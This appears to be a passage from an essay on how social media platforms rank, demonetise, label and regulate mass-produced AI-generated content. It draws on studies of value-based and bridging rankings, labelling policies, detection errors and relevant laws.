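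### Asking people what they want

A platform could let people say what they want instead of guessing from their reactions. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model estimates how strongly each post expresses 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and pleasure. Each user weights the values, and the system combines the weights and estimates into a score for each post. This resembles X's formula, with values in place of reactions.

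In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed in its usual order and reordered by values they had chosen, without being told which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less easily when they combined several values. The two orders were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 across 188 feeds.

But people can recognise a feed without being better off with it. Slop can also express good values. The "Made it with my own hands" captions on AI-generated images of carvings on Facebook appeal to achievement and perhaps to caring, so a ranking based on those values might promote them. If platforms adopted such rankings, producers would have a reason to write for the model that labels values, just as they now write for likes.

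People also find it hard to describe a feed. They may ask for funny posts without considering how much sarcasm they can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed of Bluesky posts they would like. A language model then interviewed some of them about details and awkward cases, while the others revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the feed based on their first description, and 23% were neutral. Among people who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly, so the interview seems to have helped more than a second try alone.

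Few people will sit through an interview about their feed, and most rarely use the controls they already have. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that asks short questions while people watch YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest avoiding that subject. It then adds and removes videos and simulates the user's behaviour to steer YouTube's recommendations.

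They tested it with 15 people for ten days. Those who received the questions wanted 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% for those who had to set and update their preferences unprompted. They also refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times in the other group, which would be one change among seven people. The sample is tiny, but the contrast suggests that a "show less AI" setting buried in a menu will do little for most users. The method would also make YouTube's records of what people watch less accurate if many people used software to simulate their viewing.

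### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Suppose there are equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers. One post is approved of by 60% of the left-wing readers and none of the right-wing readers, and another by 25% of each group. The first post has more approval overall, 30% to 25%. A ranking that scored each post by its approval in the group that liked it less would put the second post first, 25% to 0%.

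X already applies this idea to the notes its users write on misleading posts. It shows a note only if raters who have often disagreed find it helpful. That makes it harder for one side to get a partisan note shown, but agreement is uncommon. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, raters agreed on only about a third of the notes on AI-generated media. A feed can't wait for such ratings on every post, so it would have to predict them, and those predictions could be wrong in the same ways as predictions of likes.

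Bridging is better suited to political slop than to slop in general. It should lower the rank of a generated picture that insults one party's voters, but a generated picture of a kitten may please both sides equally and rise in the ranking.

### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

Even a small change to a ranking can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of brief videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

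During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. For someone who usually spent an hour on the app late at night, that would be about nine extra minutes. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. The campaign let those people show their interest, and the recommendation system learned from it and kept showing them similar videos. The changes in users' feeds after the campaign fit this explanation.

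The same could happen with measures against slop. If a platform showed people some generated clips to ask whether they wanted fewer, it might discover who would watch them and recommend more. Li and Gao's simulation can't capture such effects because its ranking model never learns from the results of the new rule. Platforms would need to run their tests for months and track total use and the mix of videos, as well as whatever the change was meant to improve.

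### Refusing to pay for mass production

Platforms can also make slop less profitable without changing the ranking. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that its existing ban on paying for repetitive videos covers mass-produced ones. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the change as a limit on earnings from AI-generated rip-offs of other creators' work, and adds that X has restricted earnings from deepfakes.

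A rule against mass production has the advantage of targeting how people make slop rather than the tools they use. It should still allow the kitten clips of the student in the Philippines, who spends an hour or two on each one. Adavia Davis's six-hour sleep documentaries are a harder case because he makes them cheaply from a formula, but each one is new and people may find it useful.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that limits on pay were still rare.

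| Policy on generated content | Platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Any explicit rule | 27 |
| Applying existing content rules to it | 25 |
| Disclosure or labels | 18 |
| Limits on earning money from it | 6 |
| Special limits on posting or sharing it | 5 |
| Controls over how much of it users see | 4 |

The six that limited pay were mostly communities for writers and artists, such as Medium, Pixiv and DeviantArt. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit banned all earnings from generated content. SoundCloud approved AI music for payment only if people had made it with the site's own AI partners. None of the big video platforms was among the six, though Gao and colleagues collected their data just before YouTube's announcement.

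How well such rules work depends on which videos a platform checks. In the earlier example, a generated clip costs $0.10 and earns $1.10 on average. If YouTube caught such clips at random and refused to pay for them, it would have to catch 91% to make them unprofitable. But the profit comes entirely from the one clip in a thousand that becomes a hit. YouTube could remove most of the incentive by having people check only very popular videos before it pays for them, which is far more practical than checking every upload.

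A minimum view count, such as the 10 million Shorts views in 90 days that YouTube will soon require, is easier to enforce but less precise. In the same example, a hit brings 5 million views, so a creator would need two hits. Someone who posts 50 generated clips a week has about a 14% chance of getting two in that time. Someone who posts two careful clips a week has about a 3% chance, even though each careful clip is ten times as likely to succeed. The threshold would therefore cut off many slop producers but an even larger share of careful creators.

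In Chaimanowong's model, no bonus based only on revenue can exactly restore the original mix of content. In practice, a platform has to judge something about the content itself.

Deezer's figures are the closest thing to a measured result. AI tracks earn very little there, because the company withholds pay for fraudulent streams and doesn't recommend the AI tracks it detects. Yet daily uploads of AI tracks more than quadrupled in 18 months. Deezer's rules seem to have protected musicians' income without discouraging uploads. One likely reason uploads kept growing is that a distributor can send the same track to many services, so including Deezer costs the maker almost nothing.

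Rules on pay also don't affect people who earn their money elsewhere, such as those who sell coaching or send their followers to scams and websites full of ads.

### From optional labels to limited reach

Labels are more common than limits on pay, but platforms differ in what they label. TikTok's definition covers images, video and audio that AI has made or modified. Pixiv's covers only works made entirely or mostly by AI. YouTube requires disclosure only for realistic content. It usually puts the label in the expanded description, where few people are likely to look, but shows a more prominent one on videos about subjects such as health, news and elections.

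A label does little to discourage slop if it doesn't reduce the maker's reach or pay, which Cao notes is the case with YouTube's. At the end of August 2026, Meta's Instagram announced that it would restrict the reach of profiles that feature AI-generated people without saying so. It also renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile", according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026). The change did not affect other kinds of slop, as Bell noted in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (2026).

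In October an artist complained that people were using AI to copy his work on Instagram. Adam Mosseri, who runs the app, replied that a ban on AI content would be impractical but that Instagram wanted to stop such copying. *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him saying that Instagram does not reduce the reach of AI content "just for being AI content". Mosseri wanted the ranking to show people what they like, whether or not AI made it, and admitted that it sometimes makes mistakes.

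On 2 December Meta extended its policy to ordinary posts on Instagram and Facebook. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, people must now label realistic AI-generated images, as they already had to do for video and audio. If Meta detects an unlabelled item, it limits the item's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule are no longer recommended to new people. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, says this puts more of the responsibility on creators.

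The policy is only days old, so its effects are unknown. It also targets deception more than slop. It exempts obviously unreal content, including a popular genre of soap operas about fruit. A producer can still post 50 poor clips a day if they look like cartoons or carry a label.

Some platforms go further and restrict AI-generated content. Snapchat announced that it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. This could greatly reduce how many people see slop there, but it applies equally to AI-generated videos made with care. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI-generated answers. When it showed some users a banner about this rule, it received fewer reports of AI-generated posts, with no significant change in how many answers people wrote. A reminder may therefore work where people agree on what the site is for.

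Other platforms leave more to the user. Pinterest has a setting that reduces AI content in the feed, LinkedIn lets people report comments as AI slop, and TikTok has expanded its labels and its lessons on recognising AI. People who enjoy generated content can still see it, but most of these options help only people who make the effort to use them.

Companies may also overstate how many people notice a label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts a label view whenever the "AI info" label appears on a screen. Like a view counted at the first frame of an autoplaying video, a label view doesn't show whether anyone looked.

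### Detection errors and reasons to hide

Labels and filters work only if platforms can tell what AI made. Many generators attach a hidden record to their output, which platforms can read automatically. People can remove this record, and models that run on people's own computers may not attach one. Gao and colleagues also cite a study in which platforms often failed to label AI content that carried a standard record. Some platforms add classifiers that look for signs of AI in the content itself, but these miss some AI content and flag some human work.

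Meta discovered one such problem in 2024, when its "Made with AI" label appeared on content with only minor AI edits. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* recounts that creators were surprised and that Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording was less misleading but also less informative, since it covers both a retouched photograph and an invented scene.

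Wrongly flagging a video does more harm when the platform limits its reach than when it only adds a label. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 realistic videos are unlabelled AI content, and a system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. Of the 98 videos it flags, 18 are not AI-generated. A label would cause the creators of those 18 some embarrassment, but limited reach would also lose them views and income until someone corrected the mistake. Meta offers a review, but in 2025 Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal against a wrong AI label. Medium removed people from its payment program for charging for AI-written stories and allowed no appeal.

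Creators also have a reason to hide their use of AI. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model creators who know that viewers value labelled content less and that the platform may catch them if they omit the label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clip earns $100 without a label, $80 with one, and $40 if the platform catches the creator leaving the label off. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, leaving it off earns $88 on average, so the creator does that. At 50% it earns $70, and the creator does better to add the label. Both choices earn the same when the chance is one in three.

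A platform can therefore get more honest labels by improving detection or increasing the penalty. Meta's penalty for a first offence is mild, because a creator who adds the label afterwards becomes eligible for recommendations again, so some producers may wait to see whether Meta notices. A delay in recommendations could still hurt a clip about the day's news, and losing recommendations after repeated offences should matter most to people who post in bulk.

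In Wu and colleagues' model, compulsory disclosure increases a platform's profit only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. The rule mainly discourages people from using AI when AI content is poor, and discourages useful work when it is very good. As AI improves, the most profitable policy shifts from strict enforcement to partial checks and finally to none. Creators as a group earn less under compulsory disclosure, even when the platform gains.

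These conclusions are about profit. A label helps someone who wants to know whether a video of an explosion is real, even if it reduces the platform's revenue. The model still gives a reason to expect that platforms will lose interest in enforcing labels as generated content gets better and becomes harder for viewers to recognise.

### What the law requires

Laws can require labels even where platforms would profit from dropping them. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. This should make detection easier for platforms, at least for content from companies that comply. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further by covering generated content of every kind and its distribution in public online spaces. When Gao and colleagues did their research, no other country had a nationwide rule that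 broad.

The United States has focused on particular harms. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and several states restrict political deepfakes. These laws cover some of the worst items but not ordinary slop.

The EU's Digital Services Act also regulates how platforms are designed. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to users' mental well-being, and its preamble mentions designs that may encourage addictive behaviour. That could apply to autoplay and endless feeds whether people or machines made the videos. The act doesn't specify how platforms should score posts, but it requires the largest ones to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. A chronological feed can meet this requirement, though switching people to one had no significant effects in Gauthier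 and colleagues' experiment.
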